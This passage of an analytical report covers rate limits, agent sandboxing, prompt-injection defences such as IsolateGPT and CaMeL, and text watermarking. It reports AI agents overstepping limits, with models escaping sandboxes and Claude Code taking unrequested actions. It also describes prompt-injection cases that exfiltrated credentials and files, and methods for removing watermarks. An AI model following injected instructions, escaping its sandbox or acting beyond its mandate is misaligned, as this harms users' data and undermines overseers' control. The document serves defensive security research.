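When p is small, a limit delays a successful attack. At fifty attempts a day, one account needs 20 days to make 1,000 attempts and 200 days to make 10,000, which gives someone reading the logs a fair chance to notice.

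### Extracting memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, such as private emails or pages of a copyrighted book. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues measured this risk by the number of queries an attacker would need. A model meets their standard at level b if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to make it emit any protected passage of a given length. At b = 32, that is about 4.3 billion attempts.

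At 4,000 requests a minute, one account would need about two years to make 4.3 billion requests, while 100 accounts would need about a week. The model produces a passage at b = 0 on the first try, so a rate limit doesn't protect it.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on BookSum, a collection of literary texts. At b = 32, 20% of the passages counted as extractable from the original model. Two rounds of further training, one to follow instructions and one to discourage word-for-word copying, reduced that to 0.4%. Adding what the paper calls API limits lowered it to 0.03%.

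These estimates assume a worst-case attacker who already has the text before the passage and always picks the best settings for the model, so real attackers would do worse. The paper's text describes the API limit as a cap on how many candidate tokens' probabilities a user can see, but the graph it cites varies the number of attempts. The 0.03% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a cap on queries alone can achieve. Training achieved a fiftyfold reduction, and the API limits, whichever kind they were, achieved a further thirteenfold one.

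### One request, many accounts

When an attacker makes only one attempt, N = 1 and the formula for repeated attempts reduces to p, which a rate limit can't lower. Most prompt injection works this way. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also get many attempts without using any of their own allowance, because each agent that reads the page counts as one attempt. If the instructions succeed against one agent in 1,000 and 1,000 employees' agents read the page independently, the chance of at least one success is again 63%, even though no account has made more than one request.

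Extra accounts weaken the limit more directly. If each has its own bucket, k accounts can make

k(B + rT)

requests. An attacker with 100 accounts and a limit of fifty attempts a day gets through 10,000 attempts in two days instead of 200. Real campaigns to copy models have used thousands of accounts.

Providers respond by making each additional account harder to get or less useful. Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, so creating more keys within it doesn't raise them. It may also start new customers on an "Evaluation" tier below the standard limits, which it describes as a measure against fraud and abuse. Low starting limits reduce B and r for new accounts, so an attacker needs more accounts or has to wait while they build up a history.

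### The cost to heavy users

*Equinox* (2025) criticises fixed quotas of requests per minute for wasting capacity, since they refuse work even when machines are idle. A provider could instead use a scheduler that serves the customers who have used least first and lets anyone take the leftover capacity. This would help a laboratory that wants to process a million documents overnight, but it would also remove the ceiling on use, so a thief could take all the spare capacity at quiet times. Refusing work at those times is therefore part of a fixed limit's security purpose.

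Heavy users also delay each other's work. In the systems that *Dispatch Control* studied, a refused call waits and retries while occupying one of a fixed number of worker slots, so one department's bulk job can delay another's urgent request. Counting only requests made this worse. When tokens were the scarce resource, the request-based methods served urgent and routine work equally, although they were meant to prioritise urgent work.

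The usual reply is that limits can rise with verified identity. A verified hospital could get a larger allowance than an account opened this morning with a prepaid card. Anthropic already raises limits automatically, though based on usage history and account standing rather than identity checks as such.

Verification makes it harder to open fake accounts in bulk, but verified accounts get higher limits, which make each one more valuable to a thief. A key stolen from a customer on Anthropic's top standard tier has a monthly spending cap of $200,000, compared with $500 on the lowest of the three tiers. A large customer can reduce that risk by setting its own cap just above what it expects to spend, though it will then face an occasional interruption in a busy month.

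## What does sandboxing plugins and tools guarantee, and where does it fail?

A sandbox can block actions that an agent attempts because of instructions hidden in a web page, whereas logins and rate limits don't stop the agent from following those instructions. The sandbox guarantees that any action outside a set boundary fails, whatever the model outputs, provided the organisation has drawn the boundary in the right place and the software enforcing it has no flaw that an attacker can exploit. It guarantees nothing about actions inside the boundary.

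### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox starts by separating a tool from the rest of the computer. The lightest way to do this is a *process sandbox*, in which the tool runs as an ordinary program but the operating system blocks some actions, such as opening a file or making a connection. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap does it on Linux. The limits must also cover every program the tool starts, or a script it launches could do what the tool itself can't.

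A *container* gives the tool its own files and its own list of running programs, though it usually shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes full control inside it must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Stronger separation generally takes more memory and a longer start-up.

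The second part is the *file boundary*, which determines the folders a tool can reach and what it can do there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, lists three settings for a folder in its desktop agent: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the sandbox has to work out where the link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

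*Egress control* does the same for the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sandbox has no direct internet access and connects only to a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains.

The last part is keeping credentials outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox holds only a limited credential that the proxy accepts. If the agent tries to upload code to the hosting site GitHub, the proxy checks that the upload goes to the agreed branch of the project, attaches the real token and forwards the request. An injected instruction can make the agent misuse that connection, but it can't copy the real token, because the token is never in the sandbox. The intruder who asked METR's agent for its API key would have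 got nothing useful from such a setup, although they could still have used the agents at METR's expense.

### Why file and network limits need each other

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step in the prompt told the agent to read the file holding the colleague's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. The same instruction could arrive in a web page, and a sandbox would handle it the same way.

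| | Any address allowed | Only approved addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Any file allowed** | The credentials leave | The sending step fails, but the agent can change files outside the sandbox and may get out that way |
| **Only the project folder allowed** | The credentials are safe, but project files can leave | Both steps fail |

The top right cell is the least obvious. If an agent can write anywhere on the computer, it can alter a script that another program later runs without restrictions, and that program can then make the forbidden connection. Anthropic therefore treats each limit as ineffective without the other.

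### Isolation between plugins

A single boundary around all of an agent's tools doesn't protect the tools from one another. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two invented ride-hailing apps. One app's description included an instruction to add $10 to every fare its rival quoted. Both descriptions were in the same prompt, so the model followed the instruction and the rival looked more expensive.

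In IsolateGPT, each app runs as a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A trusted *hub* receives the user's request, chooses an app and gives that app only the data it needs. The dishonest ride-hailing app can still give its own model the same instruction, but that model never handles the rival's fare.

Some jobs need two apps to cooperate, such as attaching a file from a cloud drive to an email. The apps exchange messages through the hub:

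1. The email app asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, without learning which app provides it.
2. The hub returns the format that the request and the reply must follow.
3. The email app fills in the request, and the hub shows it to the user. It adds a warning if the plan it made at the start didn't include this cooperation.
4. If the user agrees, the hub passes the request to the drive app.
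5. The reply comes back through the hub, again with the user's permission.

The software that passes the messages contains no language model, so persuasive text can't change its rules. The hub also asks the user before sharing data supplied for one app with another. In the version without isolation, a flight-booking app received details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had entered to arrange a doctor's appointment. With isolation, the user could refuse to share them, but then had to enter the booking details by hand.

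Wu and colleagues tested both versions, running on GPT-4, against 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, while with isolation 7.6% (about 121) reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. The success rate with isolation would therefore lie between zero, if the user heeds every warning, and 7.6%, if the user approves everything. Many of the other attacks failed simply because GPT-4 ignored the injected text.

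IsolateGPT deliberately does not address attacks that stay inside one app. A malicious email can still take over the email app and misuse the mailbox, although IsolateGPT asks the user before any irreversible step, such as sending a message.

Isolation did not reduce the system's success rate on test tasks that involved apps. It slowed the system by less than 30% on 75.73% of the 103 test queries, but 42 of those queries needed no app.

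| Type of query | Queries | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several separate apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several cooperating apps | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Tasks with several apps took about twice as long, and isolation between apps matters most for these tasks. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, model use cost 1.85 times as much. Wu and colleagues had not optimised their prototype, which started every app afresh for each query. But they approved every permission automatically in the test, so the times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading the dialogs.

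### How people answer permission prompts

IsolateGPT's protection depends on those dialogs, but users may not read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of a coding agent's requests are presumably harmless. But Anthropic also reports that as users saw more prompts, they paid less attention to each, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

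A sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask the user for permission, because the agent can work freely inside the boundary and needs approval only to cross it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining prompts more carefully.

A second model can also approve or reject each command in the user's place. Anthropic's version blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Models have also become better at resisting injected instructions. On one public test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. These defences reduce how often a sandbox has to stop something, but they can't replace the sandbox.

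### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish the message the employee asked for from one that a supplier's web page asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that separates planning from reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the employee who wants a supplier's page summarised and emailed to a colleague, the steps are:

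1. A *privileged* model reads only the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program: fetch the page, summarise it, email the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the fetched page without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
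5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Hidden instructions on the page might corrupt the summary, but they can't add a second email, because the plan was complete before any model read the page.

The tags deal with a subtler attack. Suppose the employee had asked the agent to email the sales contact named on the page. Whoever controls the page could then divert the message by changing the address there, without adding a step to the task. A policy can block email to addresses from untrusted sources, but it would also block genuine addresses unless the employee confirmed them.

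Fixing the plan therefore protects the choice of actions, but the data used in those actions is only as safe as the policy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this with attacks that planted false data but issued no commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with a fixed plan but no policy. Adding a normal policy lowered the rate only to 23.1%, while a strict policy that also tracked the indirect influence of untrusted data lowered it to zero. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

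CaMeL was the most effective defence overall against injected commands in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten defences on five models using attacks that a program rewrote after each failure. Rewording an attack helps little against CaMeL because it doesn't try to recognise attacks by their wording. By contrast, the filter PIGuard blocked every standard attack on the small model GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. However, CaMeL also caused the largest loss of ordinary task success on four of the five models.

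In some of the lost tasks, the steps are written in the untrusted text. If an employee asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the privileged model can't write a plan because it isn't allowed to see the list. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar difficulty, since the next click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for every screen it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for simpler text-based tasks. With these plans, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch, for example if an advertisement looked like a cookie notice and the agent clicked it.

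The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The first two agents safely treated an instruction planted in the applicant database as data. But the second included it in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

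Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The difference between the last two matters because 0.2% is an average over ready-made attacks, and a real attacker would choose the one that works.

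CaMeL checks its policies only when a tool is called, so a long job can fail at its last step after using a lot of computing time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before the first tool runs. For example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval, and send back an explanation so the planner can add the missing step.

### Matching the boundary to the product

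Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Boundary | What the agent can still damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | Anthropic's servers | A container that lasts for one session | Temporary files |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer | A process sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder and blocks the network by default | The project |
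| Claude Cowork, for office work | The user's computer | A virtual machine that can see the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder | Those folders, and any services the user connects |

Whether a sandbox should allow exceptions depends partly on who would have to judge them. A programmer can usually tell whether a command is dangerous by reading it, so Claude Code can ask for permission to cross the sandbox's boundary. Most office workers can't, so Anthropic argues that their sandbox should always be on and allow no exceptions.

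Cowork also shows how parts of a system end up outside the boundary. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out and kept only the code the agent runs in the virtual machine. It also moved out local MCP servers, the plugins installed on the user's computer. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some needed to reach other programs on the computer. These plugins now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which to allow. The virtual machine therefore limits what the code the agent runs can reach, but not what a malicious local plugin can do.

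Companies found that the virtual machine's isolation also prevented the security software on their employees' computers from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these logs don't replace live monitoring.

### Harm that the boundary allows

An agent with permission to edit a folder can ruin its contents even when there is no attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes a benchmark of agents doing more than their users asked. When the researchers removed the sentence that stated the limits of the task, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. All of these actions were within the agent's permissions, so a sandbox with the same permissions would have allowed them.

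Harm inside the sandbox can also outlast a session. If an injected instruction gets the agent to write hostile text into its memory or settings folder, the agent may read that text again each time it starts. Deleting the container after every session removes whatever was stored in it, but an agent that can't remember earlier sessions is less useful for long projects.

Data can also leak through approved addresses. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted destinations included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

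Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything anyone can do there. It added a proxy that lets through only requests carrying the session's own token, so an upload with someone else's key now fails. The same weakness can affect any service where an attacker can open an account, such as a file host or a public code repository. To close it, the proxy has to check whose account a request uses and what the request does, as well as the address it goes to.

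### Lists of forbidden commands

Many coding agents rely on a simpler boundary, a *denylist* of commands that the agent must never run. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 such lists from public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They wanted to find out whether a list that blocks one way of doing something, such as reading a secret file, also blocks the other ways.

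A language model suggested commands that might perform each of seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting. The researchers ran every suggestion in a sandbox and kept only those that worked. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one of the working commands. The true shares may be higher, because the model probably didn't suggest every command that works.

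Repairing the lists would be tedious. On the Linux system Chen and Lin used, a list meant to block file reading needed 217 more commands on average, while one meant to block changes to file permissions needed only three. List writers were more likely to miss less popular commands. They also tended to leave out commands with several uses, perhaps to keep the harmless uses available. The study inferred what each writer wanted to block from the commands already on the list, so some of the gaps may be deliberate.

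Rashidi cites the result as evidence that deployed policies are weak, but it offers little evidence about sandboxes that the operating system enforces. A denylist checks the text of a command before it runs, whereas a file boundary blocks access when a program tries to open the file, so all 217 commands fail at the same point. To keep an agent away from a secret file, an organisation should therefore put the file outside the sandbox and use a denylist only to catch obvious mistakes.

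### Flaws in the enforcing software

The guarantee also fails when the sandbox or the agent around it has a vulnerability. Rashidi confirmed four that developers have since patched. One, a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used program for running containers, let a specially built container reach the host computer's files. Another let attackers inject commands through the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio.

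The other two affected Claude Code just after a user opened a project, when the agent is supposed to ask whether the user trusts the project before doing anything else. One flaw let the project's code run before the user had answered, and the other let a malicious project steal data, including API keys. Anthropic traced three similar reports to the same mistake of reading a project's settings at start-up. It fixed this by not reading the settings until the user has agreed.

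Coding agents also had their own category at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new vulnerabilities. The rules excluded jailbreaks and any attack that needed the agent's permission checks turned off. Contestants had to cross a real security boundary while the agent was doing an ordinary job, such as reading a web page or a code repository. According to Rashidi, they demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A single bug in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries broke Cursor. Several of the attacks on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the companies already knew about. The contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 new vulnerabilities across all categories, but there is no comparable figure for how often such attacks succeed outside a contest.

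Capable models have also occasionally got out of sandboxes themselves, both in tests with deliberately weakened containers and while trying to finish ordinary tasks.

Anthropic found that the standard components held up and its own additions failed, including the proxy that let files be sent to the attacker's account. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines have withstood years of attacks, while a new proxy may have had only a few weeks of testing. The runc flaw shows that widely used components can fail too, but their fixes reach everyone who installs updates, whereas an organisation that writes its own proxy has to find and fix the flaws itself.

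Choosing between kinds of boundary is harder, because researchers rarely test them side by side. Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, which limits what an agent may do with each tool or file. None compares the two approaches on the same attacks. Every enforcement method in the review also assumes that the policy is correct, so the reported success rates leave out mistakes like approving a domain without considering everything an attacker could do there.

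## What does watermarking text guarantee, and where does it fail?

Logins, rate limits and sandboxes can't control an answer once someone copies it out of the chat window. A watermark stays in the wording, so the provider can still test the text months later, wherever it turns up. The test gives statistical evidence that a particular model chose many of the words. That evidence is strong only if the provider applied the watermark and the text is long, varied and at most lightly edited.

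### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and ordinary software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The watermark adjusts the scores just before the pick:

1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator. Some versions use several preceding tokens.
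2. The generator selects a share g of the vocabulary, often half, as the *green list*.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The software picks a token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with a new green list.

If the green tokens had a combined probability p before the bonus, they now have

p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, a 50% probability of choosing a green word rises to 88%, but a 1% probability rises only to 7%. The model therefore usually writes a green word when many words would do, but when only one word fits, it nearly always writes that word, whether or not it is green.

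The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. It then computes a score, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here gT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. The score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the text's green-token count exceeds gT.

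Suppose g is 0.5 and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 100,000 passages. *BiMark* (2025) notes that this false-alarm rate follows from the score, whereas the rate of misses depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but repeating a phrase also repeats its pattern of green tokens, so a careful detector counts each repeated pair of tokens only once.

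### How edits weaken the mark

If someone replaces half of those 200 tokens with unmarked ones, the remaining 100 include about 65 green tokens and the replacements add about 50, for a total of 115. The z-score falls to about 2.1, a level that roughly one in 60 unmarked passages reaches. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the length, a checker would need about 800 tokens of similarly edited text to get back to 4.2. If a fraction f of the marked tokens remains, the required length rises by a factor of 1/f².

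Even this is too optimistic, because replacing a token also changes the green list for the token after it. Replacing one block of 100 tokens does little extra damage. But if someone replaces every second token, each remaining original token follows a new one, so whether it is on the green list is random and the expected score is zero. Replacing tokens at random falls in between, with a score of about 1.1.

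A provider can avoid this extra damage by using one green list throughout. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes such a variant, which withstands editing better but is easier for an outsider to reverse-engineer.

### SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can slightly lower the quality of its writing. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, can leave the probabilities unchanged on average and mark only the random choice between likely words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a small knockout tournament for every token:

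1. A program combines the key with the four preceding tokens to produce a random seed.
2. The seed assigns each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each of m rounds.
3. The program draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round value advances, and a coin toss settles ties.
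5. The winners meet in further rounds, each with its own values, until one token is left. The model writes that token.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, so software can calculate each token's chance of winning without running the matches.

A one-round tournament shows why a word's average probability doesn't change. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If "overcast" has the value 1 and "grey" has 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 75%. In another context the values may be reversed, which lowers its chance to 25%, or equal, which leaves it at 50%. Its average chance across all contexts is still 50%. But 62.5% of winning words have the value 1, compared with 50% of words in unmarked text. The detector averages these values over all tokens and rounds,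 then compares the result with a threshold.

Dathathri and colleagues call this setting *non-distortionary*. If the same four tokens recur within an answer, the system leaves the next choice unmarked, because repeating the same bias can trap a model in a loop. The setting preserves the quality of each answer but makes several answers to the same question more alike. A *distortionary* setting puts more than two candidates in each match, which makes the mark easier to detect but lowers quality somewhat.

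Google tested the non-distortionary setting on live traffic in Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google also ran a smaller, reproducible test and published its data. People compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma, one of Google's open models, gave to 3,000 questions, and they showed no significant preference on any of five measures of quality.

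The live test measured quality, not how well the mark could be detected. Google ran it and published only overall totals, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. Their test on two other open models supports the result for prose. In that test, an AI judge chose marked answers over unmarked ones about half the time (50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other).

Gemini has carried the mark since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models, to comply with European law. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, including older ones. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

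OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, *textGrain*, in October 2026. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the method combines the green-list idea with an earlier non-distorting method by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that only eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the European Union will carry the watermark by default.

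### Short answers and code

A watermark works only where the model has a real choice of words. In the one-round tournament, the winner has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1 if two words are equally likely, but only a 50.5% chance if one word is 99% likely and the other 1%. The excess over the 50% expected at random is about 25 times smaller in the second case, so a detector would need roughly 640 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence.

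Nemecek and colleagues measured how often a detector finds the SynthID-Text watermark in answers to open-ended questions. OpenAI has published similar figures for textGrain, and Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* reports them with their conditions. Both used thresholds meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

| Watermark and test | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
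|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B | 39% found | 59% found |
| SynthID-Text on Llama-3.1-8B | 39% found | 56% found |
| textGrain, OpenAI's test on prose such as psychology | about 80% found | about 95% found |

The table doesn't show that textGrain is the better method, because the models and texts differ. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average as their detector, while Google's public software includes a trained detector. OpenAI says that in its own comparison, textGrain matched or exceeded SynthID-Text.

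In principle, much shorter texts can be enough. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* puts the theoretical minimum at around 20 words. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' original experiments, the average detection score passed 5 after 35 tokens when the model used beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one. But such results need strong watermark settings or text where the model has an unusually free choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

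Watermarks are especially difficult to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues had the same two open models solve 364 programming problems ten times each, with and without SynthID-Text. The detector would score a random marked program higher than a random unmarked one only 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, compared with 50% by chance. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in 100 reached 200 tokens.

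Many programmers objected to Anthropic's announcement because they feared the mark would spoil their code. In this test, the effect on Gemma was too small to measure. On Llama, there was a small but real drop: 60.7% of marked programs passed their tests, against 63.8% of unmarked ones. The green-list method can do more harm. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) found that marking every token made programs fail more often, and that marking only the tokens where the model had a real choice largely solved the problem. Anthropic says it applies no mark where the code needs an exact term, although comments in the code can carry one. A checker therefore has little chance of recognising a short generated program.

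### What a detector's result means

A watermark doesn't restrict what a model can write. A phishing email works just as well with a watermark, which can at best help someone connect the email to a model later.

Anthropic says its key can be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, which is different from establishing authorship. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the mark. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable. If a student takes an argument from Claude but writes it up unaided, the text carries no mark.

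A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, which may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected, or may come from an unmarked model. A positive result can also mislead when few of the texts being checked are generated. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

| Generated essays among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
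|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | about 10 | 55% |

The school can set a stricter threshold to wrongly flag fewer human-written essays, but the detector will then miss more generated ones. Longer essays reduce both kinds of error. Google's released detector also has a third result, "uncertain", for scores between two thresholds, where a verdict would most often be wrong.

The 1% rate also applies only to text with no watermark. A human essay that a model has partly edited falls between unmarked and fully watermarked text, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text.

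### Paraphrase and translation

Ordinary edits quickly weaken a watermark, according to OpenAI's figures. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The passages were not especially short, at 400 tokens each.

SynthID-Text is open to the same kind of damage, because each token's values depend on the four tokens before it. A marked token counts toward detection only if it and those four tokens are unchanged. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves about 59% that still count (0.9⁵), and replacing 25% leaves about 24%.

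Rewording the text with a second model weakens the watermark much more, and translating it with another model removes it. The second model may add its own watermark, but only that model's provider can detect it. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared detector, so a teacher who wanted to rule out several chatbots would have to ask each company separately.

Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 users had starred a program on GitHub advertised as removing the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

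Researchers find it hard to say which watermark is most robust. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, built a common test platform with ten watermarking methods and twelve removal attacks, and found that design choices affect how well a mark survives. *MarkSec* (2026) found that the ranking of attacks also depends on how success is defined and which automatic check of text quality is used. An attack can remove the mark by turning an essay into nonsense, but few attackers would want the result. A claim that a watermark "survives paraphrasing" is therefore incomplete without the length of the text, the false-alarm rate and the standard for acceptable writing.

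### The impossibility proof

Better design can't solve the problem completely. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without significantly lowering the text's quality.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to any other within a reasonable time. The attack then goes as follows:

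1. The attacker starts with the marked answer and makes a small random change, such as rewording a sentence.
2. If the answer is still good, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker undoes it.
3. The attacker repeats this until the text no longer depends on the original.

The final text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt. A usable detector must rarely raise false alarms, so it has to treat nearly all of those answers as unmarked, and it will almost certainly treat the attacker's text the same way. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of the method. In tests on three text watermarks, including the green-list method, the attack removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

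The assumptions are more plausible for some texts than for others. If a prompt has only a few good answers, an attacker may not be able to get from one to another through small changes, but such a prompt also leaves little room for a watermark. The attack also produces a different text, which suits a student who needs any good essay on the French Revolution but not someone who wants to keep a particular poem. The team expects the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems right, because an attacker can use one model to make the changes and another to judge them.

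A removable watermark still labels the output of everyone who doesn't try to remove it. Many people who post generated text have no reason to hide it, or don't care enough to run it through a second program. A search engine with access to a detector could therefore filter out much of the generated text on the web. Watermarks are much less useful against fraud, because the people a checker most wants to catch are the ones most likely to remove the mark. Students probably fall in between, and an effective free removal tool would make many more of them hard to catch.

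Nemecek and colleagues similarly argue that the proof refutes the fear that a watermark is inescapable, but doesn't show that removing one is easy. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that a mark can't survive an attacker who adapts. They propose that, rather than promise the mark will survive every attack, providers obtain a certificate before launch, issue signed detector reports and recalibrate the detector after launch, steps a buyer could check.

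### Models with public weights

Anyone who runs a downloaded open model controls the software that picks the tokens, so they can delete the watermarking step and don't need to attack the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the limits of SynthID-Text, along with providers that choose not to watermark their text.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed the first watermark for open-source language models in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. It builds the mark into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so there is no separate step to delete. A model can also pick up a mark by training on another model's marked text, which can help trace copies. But a user who wants unmarked text can download a model without the mark, including earlier open models that remain available.

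### Forged marks

An attacker may also want to add a watermark to text the model didn't write, for instance to make a rival's article look AI-generated or to blame a provider for a hateful message. Security researchers call this *spoofing*.

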